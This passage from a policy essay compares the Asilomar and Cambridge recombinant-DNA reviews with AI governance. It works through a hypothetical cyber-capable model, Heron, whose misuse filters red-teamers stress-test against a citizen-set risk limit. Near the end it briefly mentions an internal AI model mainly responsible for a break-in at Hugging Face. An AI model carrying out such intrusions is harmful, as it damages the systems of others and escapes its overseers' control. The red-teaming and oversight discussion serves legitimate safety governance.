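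On the last morning, the organisers asked participants to approve a statement they had spent the night writing. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against the statement. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

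Few legislatures could have acted so quickly, and the rules were cautious enough that the NIH didn't substantially relax them until the end of 1978. But the rules bound university scientists because the government funded their work, much as Stanford's panel had influence because of the grants. Companies that funded their own research didn't have to follow them. A similar meeting of AI researchers could agree on good rules for release, but the large developers would be free to ignore them.

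### Cambridge: citizens review the same research

The Asilomar rules also gave no say to the people who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

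A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed with each other and it would be very hard to find undecided ones. Some residents worried about letting scientists with an interest in the research control it.

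Sullivan instead chose residents from different walks of life. They included a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman who had once been mayor, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Another member, William LeMessurier, was a structural engineer who discovered two years later that a New York skyscraper he had engineered could fall in a storm, and told its owners. The panel was not a random sample, and some of its members knew some science, but hardly any knew much about DNA.

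The members met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the research, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. They could hire scientific consultants, examine laboratory plans and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes the panel as a kind of citizens' court, in which scientists had to prove the research safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

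In January 1977 the panel recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton reported from the council meeting that scientists on both sides were impressed. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the panel's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with Wald about the research, had only the reservation that the precautions would have been enough for more dangerous experiments. The council wrote the recommendations into law and banned P4 research in the city.

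The panel had chosen to leave aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering and consider only whether the research might harm people in Cambridge. This probably helped a great deal, because nine residents could learn enough in five months to judge a laboratory's precautions but not to decide whether humanity should alter its genes. This limit also brought the panel's work close to what Martin and Schinzinger later proposed for engineering, that representatives of the people at risk should consent on their behalf.

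David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that the law forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. But when Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns, where the same argument might still arise. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after residents objected. Scheffler argues that clear local rules helped make the Boston area the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. That is plausible, though Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and might have accepted almost any rules to be there.

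The arrangement was less solid than it looked. The council accidentally repealed its own law in 1978, and nobody seems to have noticed until Biogen applied. Vellucci also changed his mind once biotechnology looked likely to bring jobs and tax revenue. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that the mayor told him privately he would "roast" him at a public hearing but wanted the company in the city. Elected officials may represent the public better than scientists do, but the need to balance a budget can also influence their decisions.

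### Public deliberation on AI

Developers have consulted the public about AI, though on narrower questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one of the public's principles, about respecting disabled people, to the rules for Claude. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries for a similar purpose and adopted some but not all of their preferences. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI and make recommendations to politicians.

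Participants in these exercises considered how AI should behave or what governments should do about it. They did not consider whether a developer should release a particular model, and their answers did not bind any developer. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which suggestions to keep. The Cambridge panel could also only make recommendations, but it reported to a council that could make them law.

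Opinion polls can't replace a panel. Castro cites a November survey by USC Annenberg that found broad support for greater oversight of AI, but a regulator can't learn from that how much risk people would accept in return for a useful product. A panel could work that out, given time and good advice. Developers release new models every few months, so a panel couldn't spend five months on each one, but it could decide how much risk of a particular harm people are willing to accept and leave others to check each model against that limit.

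### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron that is very good at finding flaws in computer networks. The developer wants to sell access through an API and has built filters to keep attackers from misusing the model.

The legislature has already passed a law that bars anyone from releasing a model with this ability without a regulator's permission. To set the limit, the regulator brings together 50 randomly chosen citizens for several weekends. Security specialists explain what Heron-like models can do, and ethicists help the citizens check whether their answers are consistent and consider who would suffer most. Suppose the citizens will accept an average of at most one extra hospital break-in a year in return for such a model's help in repairing hospitals' security flaws. The regulator adopts this limit or publishes its reasons for choosing another, and the legislature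 can overrule the regulator's decision.

Somebody then has to turn the limit into a test. If security agencies expect about 100 people a year to make a serious attempt to misuse Heron, each attempt must have less than a 1% chance of success to keep the expected number of successes below one a year. Testers play the attacker, with a day for each attempt. If the true chance of success were 1%, the chance that *n* independent attempts would all fail would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at 299 attempts. So if 299 attempts all fail, the testers can be fairly confident that the risk is below the limit. Twenty testers could do this in three weeks. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 473 attempts in all to reach the same confidence.

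The developer's own testers could test the AI first, and outside evaluators would then run their own tests. The regulator would choose these evaluators and the developer would pay them through a common fund, so that they don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

| Task | Who does it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | The regulator, advised by citizens and ethicists | An unreasonable or outdated limit |
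| Measure the risk | The developer's testers and outside evaluators | Careless tests |
| Sign the test report | The lead tester and the lead evaluator | Errors or omissions they should have caught |
| Sign the release | The chief executive | The decision to release and any broken conditions |
| Veto the release | The regulator, in writing and within 30 days | An unjustified approval or refusal |
| Compensate victims | The developer | Harm from misuse of the model, even if nobody was careless |

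The chief executive may still hold Heron back after the regulator approves it, and should if new evidence turns up. The ethicists can publish an objection but not block the release. The lead tester can't block it alone either, because giving every worried researcher a veto would stop many safe models. But if the lead tester refuses to sign, the launch waits two weeks while the evaluators and the regulator find out why.

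### Where the example could go wrong

The calculation depends on the guess that 100 people will try to misuse Heron. If 1,000 try, a 1% chance of success could lead to ten break-ins a year instead of one. To keep to the limit, the testers would have to show that the chance was below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 failed attempts, or 30 weeks for the same twenty people. The developer could hire more testers or use AI agents for some of the attempts. It could also start by selling only to customers whose identity it has checked, which should bring the number of attackers back down. Somebody has to be responsible for the guess, but the table doesn't assign it to anyone, so the regulator should publish it together with the limit.

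An attacker may also use a trick that none of the testers thought of. Blaming competent testers would be unfair, but the hospital's patients still need compensation, so the developer pays regardless of fault. The developer also earns the revenue from Heron and can buy insurance.

After a disaster, the developer will be tempted to say that the regulator approved the model. American law is inconsistent about this defence. In 2009 the Supreme Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm to sue a drug company, even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. A year earlier, the Court had stopped a patient from suing the maker of a heart catheter that the FDA had approved under a different law. A law on AI would need to make clear that approval to release a model doesn't excuse the developer from paying for the harm it causes.

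Managers could also shift the blame to the lead tester, whose name is on the report. The report should record anything the tester asked for and didn't get. If the tester wanted another two weeks and a manager refused, the manager should be responsible for any problems the extra testing would have revealed.

The regulator, by contrast, is likely to refuse too often, because the public will blame it for approving a dangerous model but may never hear about the attacks that a rejected model would have prevented. Requiring it to publish an estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal would help, as would a right of appeal.

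If the regulator misses the 30-day deadline, it could reasonably let a hosted model go ahead, since it can still order the developer to switch the model off. But for open weights, a missed deadline would have to count as a refusal.

Heron will also change after its launch. If one team gives it access to new tools three months later while another loosens the filters, the problem of many hands returns. The developer should name one person to review such changes, and send the regulator a new report if a change makes a successful attack more likely. None of this covers a model that stays inside the company, like the one mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator would need to hear about such a model before staff started to use it or train it further.

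The regulator also has no power abroad. It could refuse to approve Heron, and a week later a company in another country could publish the weights of an equally capable model. Hospitals would then face much the same attackers without having used Heron to repair their networks. If that seemed likely, the regulator might do better to let hospitals and security firms use Heron first, and keep it from everyone else for as long as that made a difference.
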